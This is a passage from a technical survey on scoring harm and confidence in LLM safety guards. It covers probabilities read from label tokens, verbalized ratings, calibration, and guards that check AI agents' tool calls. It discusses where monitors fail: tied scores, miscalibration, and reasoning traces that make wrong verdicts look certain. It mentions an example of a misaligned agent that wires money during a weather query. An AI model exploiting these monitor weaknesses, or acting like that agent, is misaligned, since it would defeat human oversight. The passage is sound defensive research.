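An exact marginal would require adding up every possible output, and their number grows exponentially with length. Praharaj and Kasundra approximate it with a search that follows only the likely branches:

1. Run the guard on the text so far and get the probabilities of the next token.
2. Keep the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of about 0.99.
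3. Add each of these tokens to the text in turn and multiply its probability into the running total for that branch.
4. If the text now ends with a category code, add the branch's probability to that category's score.
5. Repeat from the new text, and abandon a branch when it ends, reaches a length limit or falls below a probability of one in ten million.

Most of these shortcuts lower the scores, since the search never counts the branches it drops. One can have a large effect: if the token that ends the output has a probability above 0.7, the search ignores the less likely alternatives at that point, so a 25% chance that a second category follows adds nothing to that category's marginal. Step 4 can also wrongly raise a score. Some tokenizers split numbers into digits, so the text reads "S1" before it becomes "S12", and the score for S1 includes the probability of both.

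The search also needs more computation than ordinary decoding. In the example above, greedy decoding takes five forward passes, counting the line break and the end of the output, and the full tree takes ten. With a dozen plausible categories, the tree is much larger. Praharaj and Kasundra warn that the overhead may rule out real-time use.

The scores were tested on Llama Guard 2 and 3 and on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model. The table shows AUROC averaged over categories.

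| Model | Test data | Conditional | Joint | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | Synthetic | 0.756 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| Llama Guard 2 | BeaverTails | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.705 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Synthetic | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.906 |
| Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Synthetic | 0.876 | 0.874 | 0.934 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.809 |

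The marginal ranks best in every row. The gains in F1 are smaller. For Llama Guard 3, F1 rises from 0.701 with greedy output to 0.768 on the synthetic data, and from 0.418 to 0.449 on BeaverTails.

Much of the marginal probability's AUROC gain probably comes from scoring categories that are missing from the greedy output. Conditional and joint probabilities exist only for the codes in that output, so all other categories are tied at the lowest score. That would also explain why these two methods have almost the same AUROC. A fairer comparison would be with a method that scores every category but needs little compute.

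The synthetic data also favors the marginal, which takes into account codes beyond the first, because each of the 2,300 items was meant to break at least two or three rules. Language models generated the items, and other language models checked the labels. None of the items is harmless, so the test shows whether the scores distinguish one kind of harm from another, but not whether they distinguish harm from ordinary traffic. BeaverTails is a useful outside check, although its categories don't match Llama Guard's.

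Praharaj and Kasundra report no calibration metric. A marginal of 0.536 is the guard's probability of writing "S3", but their results don't show how often content with that score breaks rule S3.

### Cheaper scores from a single output

A method that needs less computation is to read the probabilities of all the codes at the first category position. Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, give reasons to distrust it. They studied Llama 3 models that label texts with emotions or moral themes. At each step, the models tended to put nearly all the probability on the label they were about to write, and the remaining probabilities did little to predict which labels would follow. On one set of tweets, when a model wrote a second label, it was not the second most probable label from the first step in 48% to 69% of cases, depending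 on the model. Larger models and fine-tuned models had more extreme probabilities, so the problem may be worse in guards, which are fine-tuned.

Taking each label's highest probability at any step works better and still needs only one output. For Llama 3 70B on the moral themes, this reduced the total gap between the model's scores and the shares of human annotators who chose each label from 1.85 to 0.92. A small classifier trained for the task had a gap of 0.43. The method would not fix the example above, because the greedy output has only one category position, where S1 has 0.6 and S3 has 0.4, so S1 would still wrongly rank above S3.

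In *Structured Confidence–Guided Online Adaptation for LLM-based Multi-Label Classification*, Xu, Hou and colleagues also consider ordinary generation probabilities unreliable for this purpose, because they don't reflect how labels compete where the output could branch. They instead compare a label's likelihood with those of the other labels that could validly appear in its place.

### One token per category

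A guard doesn't need the tree if each category is a single token and the guard outputs only one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes an Alibaba guard of this kind. It has 28 risk labels, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons, plus "sec" for safe content. The label is the first token of the output, before any explanation, so one forward pass and one softmax give a probability for each of the 29 labels.

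Operators can set a threshold for each category and add their own categories, each coded as a single letter so that it remains one token. In one example, an online shop adds a category for prohibited goods, and a user asks for marketing copy for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. The guard puts the request in the new category with a confidence of 0.67. This is above the 0.5 threshold that Lin and colleagues use for prompts in their tests, but below the 0.8 they use for replies.

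The weakness is that the 29 probabilities must sum to 1. The guard's instructions ask for the "single most relevant category", so each score estimates the chance that a category is the best description of the content, not the chance that the content breaks that category's rule. If a message clearly breaks two rules, the two categories have to share the probability.

Suppose a guard assigns a request for help with a bomb attack probabilities of 0.46 for dangerous weapons, 0.44 for terrorism and 0.10 for safe. The published decision rule compares only the top category with its threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the message passes as safe even though the two harm categories total 0.90. Using 1 − p(safe) as the harm score avoids this error. The category probabilities can then determine which team reviews the message.

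In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) describe a general-purpose classifier from Salesforce with one token per label. When an input has several correct labels, they deliberately train the classifier to spread the probability over all of them, then select every label with enough probability. They don't publish the exact training target or the selection rule. If the target were an even split, the scores alone would not distinguish two labels that are both certain from two equally likely labels of which only one could be right, because each label would get 0.5 in both cases.

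*PGuard* (2026), from the same Alibaba group as YuFeng-XGuard, reduces competition between risk scores by using nine classifiers, one for each group of risks. The classifiers use the internal activations of the model being protected, and PGuard doesn't generate a verdict. Two risks in different groups can both score 0.9, but a higher score for one risk still lowers the scores of others in its group.

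A generative guard can eliminate competition between categories by answering a separate yes-or-no question about each one, with two-label normalization for each answer. This takes one forward pass per category. Ma and colleagues tested a version of this with Llama 3 70B. On an emotion dataset, the NLL fell from 23.9 for the probabilities at the first label to 3.6 when the model judged one label at a time, so there were far fewer confident mistakes.

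### Safe, controversial and unsafe

Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. Few training examples had that label, so the developers created more. They split the data in half and used each half to train two kinds of model, one inclined to answer "unsafe" and one inclined to answer "safe". The models trained on each half then labeled the other half, and the developers marked items as "controversial" when the two kinds disagreed. The label therefore covers borderline cases, much like the middle of a harm score.

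In strict mode, the operator treats "controversial" as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. The same choice gives two harm scores:

strict score = (p_unsafe + p_controversial) / (p_safe + p_controversial + p_unsafe)

loose score = p_unsafe / (p_safe + p_controversial + p_unsafe)

If the probabilities are 0.40 for "safe", 0.35 for "controversial" and 0.25 for "unsafe", the strict score is 0.35 + 0.25, or 0.60, and the loose score is 0.25. The guard outputs "safe", so the message passes in both modes, but a threshold of 0.5 on the strict score flags it. A threshold of 0.5 therefore doesn't always reproduce the verdict when there are three labels. Normalizing over only "safe" and "unsafe", as with a two-label guard, gives 0.25 / 0.65, or 0.38, which corresponds to neither mode.

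The better mode depends on the policy behind the test labels. For the 8B model, the Qwen Team reports an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, which has a strict policy. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation data, loose mode scores higher, at 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. For replies, the two modes' F1 scores usually differ by only a point or two.

The published averages use the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator can't know which mode is better without labeled data. An earlier 4B version trained without the middle label scored 70.2 on OpenAI's data, against 80.2 for the three-label version in loose mode. Only the three-label version was tested at two settings, and a higher threshold on the two-label model's score might have closed much of the gap.

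### The dispute over Qwen3Guard's logits

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, argue that Qwen3Guard can't have an adjustable threshold. Their own guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. They apply two-label normalization to that token and flag the content if the score reaches a threshold τ, with presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. They call these low, medium and high, which is easy to misread because the low threshold gives high sensitivity. Switching between presets may also change few decisions, because they correspond to logit gaps of only −0.85, 0 and 0.85, and many guards give most messages scores much closer to 0 or 1.

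Qwen3Guard's output starts with a line such as "Safety: Safe", followed by the categories and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, extracts these fields by matching text patterns, which discards the probabilities. Wang and Li conclude that the first-token logits are "not semantically meaningful for thresholding" and that continuous adjustment is therefore impossible.

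The guard's first output token belongs to the fixed word "Safety" whatever the content, but the label comes a few tokens later, and the guard computes a full set of logits there too. An operator can add "Safety:" to the end of the prompt and read the logits for the next token, as with the line breaks for Llama Guard 3. The label tokens probably include the space before the word, so the added text should end at the colon. If a label takes several tokens, the first is enough as long as it differs from the first tokens of the other labels.

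Wang and Li also argue mathematically that the decision in their system has a nonzero derivative with respect to the logits and that Qwen3Guard's does not. The argument fails for their own guard because a yes-or-no decision stays the same under small changes in the logits, so its derivative is zero except at the threshold, where the decision jumps and has no derivative.

Test results also contradict their conclusion. Lek and colleagues computed harm scores for Qwen3Guard 8B and found an average AUPRC of 0.941 over six datasets, the highest of the 13 guards they compared. They say they used the official template and strict mode, but they don't say which token they read. Their F1 values strongly suggest that they read the label itself and counted "controversial" as unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, they found 68.9 on ToxicChat, 68.5 on OpenAI's data and 86.6 on BeaverTails, which nearly match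 the Qwen Team's strict-mode values of 68.9, 68.8 and 86.6.

On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the AUPRC is 0.898 but the F1 is only 68.9. The scores rank the prompts well, and the F1 is low because of the 0.5 threshold, as with ShieldGemma 2B. The Qwen Team's loose mode, which flags fewer prompts, reaches an F1 of 82.8.

Reading the scores as probabilities is less safe, since the guard's average ECE is 0.138. The error was only 0.032 on replies from XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution, but 0.269 on OpenAI's moderation data. Strict mode probably causes part of the larger error, because it counts borderline content as harmful, and such content often isn't labeled harmful in OpenAI's data. The loose score might be better calibrated there, but Lek and colleagues measured calibration only in strict mode.

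## Asking the model to state a risk rating

An operator can also ask the model for a number. The prompt contains the policy and the message, then an instruction such as "Rate from 0 to 100 how likely this message is to break the policy. Reply with the number only." The operator's code extracts the number and rescales it to between 0 and 1. This verbalized rating requires no token probabilities, so it works with any hosted model that returns text.

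If the scale runs from l to u and the model writes c, the rescaled rating is

(c − l) / (u − l)

Subtracting 1 and dividing by 9 converts a rating from 1 to 10 into a score from 0 to 1, so a 7 becomes 0.67 and a 1 becomes 0. A common mistake is to divide by 10 instead, which gives the safest messages a score of 0.1. The code also needs a rule for replies that contain no number. It shouldn't score them as 0, because a model is most likely to refuse to answer when the content is alarming.

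### Likelihood, severity and confidence

Many prompts ask for a "risk score", which could mean how likely the content is to break the policy, how severe the harm would be, or how sure the model is of its verdict. Only the likelihood is a harm score. Suppose a policy bans all profanity and a user writes "My damn printer has jammed again." The message almost certainly breaks the policy, so its likelihood is about 98 out of 100, but its severity is perhaps 5. If the guard writes "unsafe", its confidence should be about 98, but if it writes "safe", perhaps because the word is so mild, its confidence should be about 2.

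Documentation can also mix up severity and likelihood. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* describes the guard's risk score as a sign of severity and calls anything from 0.8 to 1.0 a "high impact risk". But the formula Padhi and colleagues published for Granite Guardian gives the relative probability of "Yes" and "No", which is a likelihood. The printer message could easily score 0.98 and count as high impact.

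OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* is clearer about what the number means. It describes a check on AI agents' tool calls, in which a general-purpose model returns a confidence from 0 to 1 that the action is misaligned with the user's request. In the example output, a harmless weather lookup passes with 0.1, so the number rates risk. Confidence in the verdict would be close to 1. For a similar jailbreak check, OpenAI defines the number only as the confidence "for the detection". The example is a flagged message with 0.85, which could be either a risk rating or confidence in the verdict. Running the check on an obviously harmless message would show which it is.

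Operators sometimes want to know how severe content is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to write a severity score from 0 to 100. The rubric divides the scale into five bands of 20 points, from benign to extreme, using criteria such as how clear the intent is and how far the harm would reach. Platforms that disagree about mild content can then use the same guard with different thresholds. A strict platform flags everything from 20 up, a moderate one from 40, and a loose one from 60.

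Most public training data is labeled only as safe or unsafe, so a larger model scored the examples with the rubric. Ding and colleagues then rescaled its scores to 0–40 for items labeled safe and 40–100 for items labeled unsafe. A raw 70 becomes 28 in the first case and 82 in the second. They call the rescaled scores calibrated, meaning consistent with the labels. This doesn't mean that 40% of the items scored 40 are harmful, so a threshold based on how bad misses and false alarms are can't be applied to the scores directly.

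An operator can convert severity to a harm score by labeling a sample of messages and finding what fraction at each severity break the operator's policy. If 90 of 200 messages with a severity near 40 break it, the harm score at that severity is 0.45. The rubric's thresholds are a starting point that labeled examples can improve. For replies judged under the loose policy, FlexGuard's F1 rose from 77.0 to 82.4 when Ding and colleagues chose the threshold on labeled examples instead of using the rubric's threshold of 60.

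### Scale, order and anchors

The usual scale is 0 to 100, mostly out of habit. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared five scales on question-answering tests with seven models, each of which answered and then rated its confidence. It scored the ratings by how much of the available information about right and wrong answers they captured, with 1 meaning all of it. Every model scored higher with 0–20 than with 0–100, but the gains were modest. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale of 0 to 5 was too coarse.

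Training may remove the advantage of a shorter scale. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train models to state accurate confidence. With Llama 3.1 8B, training on a 0–100 scale gave an ECE of 0.041, against 0.061 on a 0–9 scale. The trained model was slightly worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it rated them high, medium or low than when it used percentages, with an average AUROC of 0.65 against 0.67. None of these tests involved moderation, so 0–20 is only a reasonable first try for a guard model.

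The order of verdict and rating also matters. When Li and colleagues had their trained Llama state its confidence before the answer instead of after it, average ECE rose from 0.108 to 0.177. In the untrained model, the order affected calibration but hardly changed the ranking. A confidence rating has to come after the verdict it rates, but a harm score can come first. One reason to put it first is that a guard that has already written "unsafe" generates the score with that word in its context, so a verdict that was close to 50/50 may well be followed by a 90.

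Anchored levels define the numbers for the model, as FlexGuard's rubric does for severity. For a harm score, the anchors would have to describe likelihood, for example "70: about seven in ten trained reviewers would flag this." Anchors such as "70: serious harm" would make the score a severity rating again.

### Bunching and ties

Models use only a small part of whatever scale they are given. On a 0–100 scale, the six main models that Dai and Wang tested used 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95.

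Models probably give round ratings partly because round numbers are common in their training text. Dai and Wang found that this tendency persisted on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Greedy decoding adds to the problem because a model that gives 85 a probability of 0.40 and 90 a probability of 0.35 writes only 85.

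Bunching limits which thresholds are possible. Suppose a guard rates 10,000 messages a day:

| Rating | Messages | Total at this rating or above |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | 190 | 250 |
| 85 | 350 | 600 |
| 80 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 20 or lower | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If a team can review 400 messages, no threshold will send it that number. A threshold of 90 sends 250 messages, and a threshold of 85 sends 600. Thresholds from 86 to 89 also send 250, because the model gave no message a rating in that range. The team could review the top 250 and then 150 of the 350 messages rated 85, but it couldn't use the rating to choose those 150 because all 350 have the same one.

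A tie at the top of the scale is worse, and OpenAI's results for its prompt injection check appear to include one. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the check had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none of the misaligned actions at a false-positive rate of 1%. A few harmless cases probably shared the highest rating with most of the harmful ones, so no threshold could separate them. The reported precision fits this explanation, since it implies that catching 80% of the 500 harmful cases meant flagging about 7 of the 500 harmless ones, or 1.5%. The default model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6% at the 1% false-positive rate.

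### Averaging over the rating tokens

If token probabilities are available, there is a way to break most ties. Instead of taking the number the model writes, one reads the probability of every possible rating at that position and computes the mean:

mean rating = Σᵢ i × q(i)

Here q(i) is the probability of rating i, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a message has probability 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 9, its mean rating is 3.5 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 7.7. A second message with 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 6 and 0.2 on 5 has a mean of 6.3. The model writes 7 for both, but ranking by the mean places the first message higher. Converting the 1-to-10 scale to a 0-to-1 scale turns 7.7 into a score of 0.74.

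The mean doesn't show when the probability is split between low and high ratings. If half the probability is on 1 and half on 9, the mean is 5, a rating the model gives no probability. An operator concerned about serious risks can instead add up the probability on high ratings, such as 7 and above, which is 0.5 in this example.

A scale that ends in 10 can make harmful content score too low. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "10" starts with the same token as "1", just as the category code "S12" starts like "S1". Suppose the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 10 a probability of 0.4. The correct mean is 9.4, but code that reads only the first token counts the 0.4 as a rating of 1 and gets 5.8. The error grows as the content gets worse, because more of the probability moves to 10.

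The simplest fix is a scale of 0 to 9. Li and colleagues used one for Qwen and Ministral, with the instruction "Never use 10", but used percentages for Llama. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that Llama 3 has single tokens for numbers of up to three digits and Qwen2.5 doesn't. To keep the 10, one can add "1" to the end of the prompt and run the model again to see how likely "0" is to follow. Word scales have the same problem if two levels start with the same token, as "very likely" and "very unlikely" do.

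This hybrid gives up the main advantage of a stated rating, which is that it requires only the model's text output. An operator who has token probabilities could instead read the probability of the label token. Averaging makes more sense for questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as severity.

### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that a stated rating is more than a rough copy of the token probabilities. The paper studied Gemma 3 27B, mostly on trivia questions, and found that the model's confidence forms at the line break just after its answer, before the position where the rating is due. Replacing the internal activations there with those from a question on which the model had been unsure lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Preventing the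 rating position from attending directly to the question and answer had little effect.

The probabilities of the answer tokens explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. So a stated rating may add information to a label-token score. But the answer's token probabilities were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for the stated confidence.

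Miao and Ungar (2026) are more pessimistic in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one direction in the activations that tracked how often the model answered a question correctly and another that tracked the confidence it stated. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. When the model answered the question and rated its confidence in the same reply, related measures of the two directions had a negative similarity, as low as −0.63.

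These results conflict less than they seem to. Miao and Ungar studied smaller models, and two directions can be at right angles even when the quantities they track rise and fall together across questions. Their result suggests asking for the rating in a separate request, while Li and colleagues got better ratings by asking after the answer. A developer could do both by pasting the guard's verdict into a second prompt that asks only for the number. This is a guess that needs testing, and it doubles the number of calls.

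The studies agree that stated confidence is too high. Miao and Ungar report an average of about 88% for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the base versions averaged 67% at most. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that before special training, the probability on the rating digits was concentrated at the high end whether the answer was right or wrong. A guard with the same problem would give its wrong verdicts nearly the same 90 or 95 as its correct ones.

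### Training the number to be accurate

Guo and colleagues reduced this overconfidence with reinforcement learning. If p is the stated confidence, the reward is 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. When the true probability of being correct is η, the expected reward is 2ηp − p². This is highest at p = η, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly.

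ConfTuner gets a similar incentive without having to sample replies and reward them. Li and colleagues take the probabilities q(i) over ratings from 0 to N and compute a tokenized Brier score:

loss = Σᵢ q(i) × (y − i/N)²

Here y is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to the rating "90%" and 0.4 to "50%". If the answer was wrong, the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.586. If the answer was correct, the loss is 0.106. Training lowers the average loss by moving probability toward ratings that match how often the model is correct.

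Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the single rating closest to η. A rating p has an expected squared error of (p − η)² + η(1 − η), and only the first part depends on p. The loss averages these errors, weighted by the probability of each rating, so putting any probability on a worse rating raises it. The tokenized Brier score equals the ordinary Brier score of the mean rating plus the variance of the ratings, so training penalizes the spread that the hybrid method relies on when it uses the mean to break ties.

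ConfTuner needs only 2,000 training questions. It lowered average ECE over five question-answering datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. However, calibration depends on the training data. Llama's ECE on general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA was 0.041 after training on that dataset and 0.231 after training on math problems. A guard would probably need training on content like its own traffic.

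ConfTuner reports no moderation tests. FlexGuard shows that a guard can learn to write a number, using a reward that shrinks as the number moves away from the target, but its target is severity. In principle, ConfTuner looks easy to adapt. If the label y records whether the content breaks the policy, instead of whether the verdict was correct, the same loss trains a harm score. It would also work if y were the share of raters who saw harm, as in Bielik Guard's training data.

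A guard may not need ConfTuner. Ordinary training on "safe" and "unsafe" labels already rewards accurate probabilities on the label token, and anyone able to retrain a guard can usually read those probabilities. Li and colleagues found that ConfTuner beat a score read from logits, but they compared a trained model with an untrained one. The method seems most useful for a guard that has to pass its score on as text.

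### Guards trained to write only a label

A general-purpose model will usually give a number when asked, but a guard fine-tuned on thousands of one-word verdicts may write "safe" regardless of the instruction, or write a number that has little to do with the content. The model card for IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B warns against any use outside the prescribed yes-or-no format. Before relying on ratings from such a guard, an operator should use labeled examples to check how often it writes a number, how many different numbers it uses, and whether harmful items get higher numbers than harmless ones.

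A guard model can be trained to state a rating as part of its output. IBM (2025) introduced "verbalized confidence" with Granite Guardian 3.2, which writes "Yes" or "No" and then a confidence level in words. In the model card's example, a user asks what to hide in a friend's apartment to make it stink, the chatbot suggests rotten eggs and dirty socks, and the guard writes "Yes" and "High". The second word is the guard's confidence in its verdict, so if the other level is "Low", the order from safest to most harmful is No/High, No/Low, Yes/Low, Yes/High. This gives only four possible scores, far fewer than the label token provides. For Granite Guardian 4.1, Mozilla.ai's *GraniteGuardian* page mentions only a "yes" or "no".

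### Ratings as thresholds in guards for AI agents

Guards that check AI agents' actions already use stated ratings. OpenAI's prompt injection check runs before a tool call and again on the data it returns, and its example configuration blocks anything with a confidence of at least 0.7. In one example of misaligned behavior, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. OpenAI tested the check on synthetic data that was half misaligned, so the precision figures need to be adjusted for the base rate in real traffic.

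Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku rate the risk of coding agents' actions from 0 to 100, with fixed rules for the clear cases. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Raising the threshold from 10 to 35 cut the share of safe actions sent for review from 88% to 26%. Turan then looked for the threshold with the lowest penalty, counting 50 points for letting a forbidden action run, 5 for running one that needed approval, and 1 for an unnecessary interruption, and found that it was the one that sent every action to a person.

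We can learn little about the ratings themselves from that result. Turan chose 125 mostly difficult actions and was the only person to label them, and two-thirds of them were dangerous. With those costs, the average is 14.5 per action if every action runs and about 0.6 if every action is reviewed, so even a guard with no information should send them all for review. Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired after 25 cases. There, fewer dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of actions for review than when it sent all of them.

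Some agent guards don't use a number. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a separate agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where the main agent works. OpenAI says this reviewer decides whether the action should run, considering the user's intent and the likely impact.

For agents, likelihood and severity both matter, and asking for them separately may be better. With Turan's costs, an interruption costs 1. A 3% chance that an action is forbidden has an expected cost of 1.5, which justifies interrupting, but a 15% chance that the action merely needed approval has an expected cost of 0.75, which doesn't. A model asked for a single "risk" number has to weigh likelihood against severity without being given the operator's costs.

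## Scores from guards that reason before the verdict

Reading a confidence score from the label token's probability works best when the guard gives its verdict immediately. Some newer guards first write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the case, and then give the verdict. This can make the verdict more accurate, but it makes the label token's probability much less informative.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

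OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, comes in two sizes, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies the content to check and a written policy, which takes the place of a fixed list of harm categories. The model then writes a reasoning trace followed by a decision, as a diagram in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* shows. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

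Mozilla.ai's library sends the policy as the system message and the content as the user message. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard* page, it also adds an instruction to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If the library finds neither word, it treats the content as a violation.

OpenAI's guard doesn't output a score, although OpenAI advertises "Reasoned decisions, not just scores". OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the guard's F1 (82.9% on OpenAI's moderation data and between 79% and 80% on ToxicChat) but no calibration figures. It also warns that the reasoning traces can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the developer's policy.

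Anyone who hosts the model can still read the probability of "VIOLATION" where the verdict begins. The code has to search for that position after the reasoning trace ends, because the trace may also contain both verdict words. Interpreting this probability is harder than extracting it.

### What the label token measures after a trace

Without a trace, the label token gives the probability of "unsafe" for a message x. With a trace r, it gives the probability of "unsafe" for that message and that trace. Most traces end in a conclusion, such as "this breaks rule 3", so the label that follows is nearly certain. The overall chance that the guard calls the message unsafe is a sum over every trace it could write:

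P(unsafe | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) × P(unsafe | x, r)

Suppose 70% of the possible traces for a message conclude that it is unsafe, and the label matches the trace's conclusion with a probability of 0.999. The overall probability of "unsafe" is then 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70. But a single run gives a score of either 0.999 or 0.001, depending on which trace the guard generates. Averaging the scores over several traces gets closer to 0.70, but requires running the guard several times.

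*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) shows that the label closely follows the reasoning trace. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters reasoned about prompts from OpenAI's moderation data and labeled them safe or unsafe. The researchers then replaced each trace with one from a different prompt with the opposite label and asked for the verdict again. The verdict flipped for 100%, 92% and 97% of the prompts, respectively, and the probability of the new verdict was still very close to 1.

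Yaldiz and colleagues call this probability extraction confidence. It measures how clearly the trace points to a label rather than how likely the label is to be right. The models followed the swapped traces even though they were about a different prompt, so the label token depends little on whether the trace fits the message. A made-up claim in a trace can therefore produce a wrong verdict with a score near 1. These were general-purpose models, but a guard trained on many traces with matching verdicts has probably learned to follow the trace at least as closely.

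Sampling more traces from the same models didn't produce less confident verdicts. With 64 traces per prompt, 94.6% to 99.8% of the verdicts on the moderation data had a probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong.

When confidence is always close to 1, the ECE nearly equals the error rate. The 8B model was wrong on 18.2% of the moderation prompts and had an ECE of 17.3%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct verdicts, lowered the error rate to 11.2% and the ECE to 10.7%. The ECE fell almost entirely because the verdicts improved, and the confidence scores were as uninformative as before.

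### Recall at a strict threshold

Scores clustered at 0 or 1 cause trouble when an operator can accept only a few false alarms. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard that reasons about text and images, and found that 99.8% of the guard's scores were at 0 or 1. With a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless content, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

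Ties alone could explain a loss of that size. Suppose a guard flags 800 of 1,000 harmful messages and 100 of 1,000 harmless ones, all with a score of 1. The operator wants only 10 false alarms but can't use the scores to rank the flagged messages, so the operator has to keep a random tenth of them. That tenth would contain about 10 harmless messages and 80 harmful ones, so recall would fall from 80% to 8%.

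The ECE of 4.3% belongs to ResponseGuard, the same paper's own guard. It generates no text, since a small classifier on top of the model computes the score. Setting aside the least confident half of its verdicts lowered the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%, so its scores help to find mistakes. But the paper reports different measures for the two guards, ECE for ResponseGuard and strict-threshold recall for the reasoning guard. The guards also have different base models and training, so the comparison can't show that the reasoning trace caused the reasoning guard's worse result.

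Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test in *Reasoning's Razor*, in which the same kind of model judged the same content with and without a reasoning trace. They used nine safety datasets and six for hallucination detection, where the model decides whether a source text supports an answer. In both modes, they added the start of the verdict to the text, then read the probabilities of the two label tokens and normalized them.

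A Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on safety reasoning traces and labels caught 40.0% of harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate without a reasoning trace, but only 13.8% when it wrote a trace before the verdict. Writing the trace raised accuracy from about 77% to 80.6%. In hallucination detection, recall with a trace fell from 82.9% at the default threshold to 35.4% at the strict threshold.

The next table gives results for models with no safety fine-tuning, averaged over the nine safety sets. "Both" is the average of the two scores for each item.

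| Model | Accuracy: trace | No trace | Both | Recall at 1% false positives: trace | No trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 67.2 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 21.7 | 33.5 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 81.8 | 30.4 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 24.1 | 36.1 | 33.0 |

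The trace lowers strict recall in every row, although the loss is only about two points for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. Fine-tuning made the gap much wider. Llama 3 8B's recall fell from 29.5% to 13.8% with a trace and rose from 31.8% to 40.0% without one. Purpose-built reasoning guards go through the same kind of training, so they may lose recall too.

After a reasoning trace, filtering flags by the fine-tuned model's scores worked about as well as dropping them at random on replies, but better on prompts. On replies from Safe RLHF, the model flagged 52.7% of the harmful items and 23.8% of the harmless ones, so dropping flags at random until the false positive rate fell to 1% would leave a recall of 2.2%. Using the scores to reach the same rate gave a recall of 1.9%. On WildGuard's replies, recall was 6.1% with the scores and 5.9% with random selection. On ToxicChat's prompts, it was 27.3%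 with the scores and 13.2% with random selection.

Chegini and colleagues also tracked the score during reasoning by stopping the trace after each token and reading the label's probability. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms also rose, which they take as evidence that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only cases that ended at "unsafe". Reasoning also removed many false alarms. Of the 1,095 safe items that Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged without a trace, it corrected 705 with one, though it wrongly flagged 63 others. However, the remaining false alarms tend to score as high as the correct flags.

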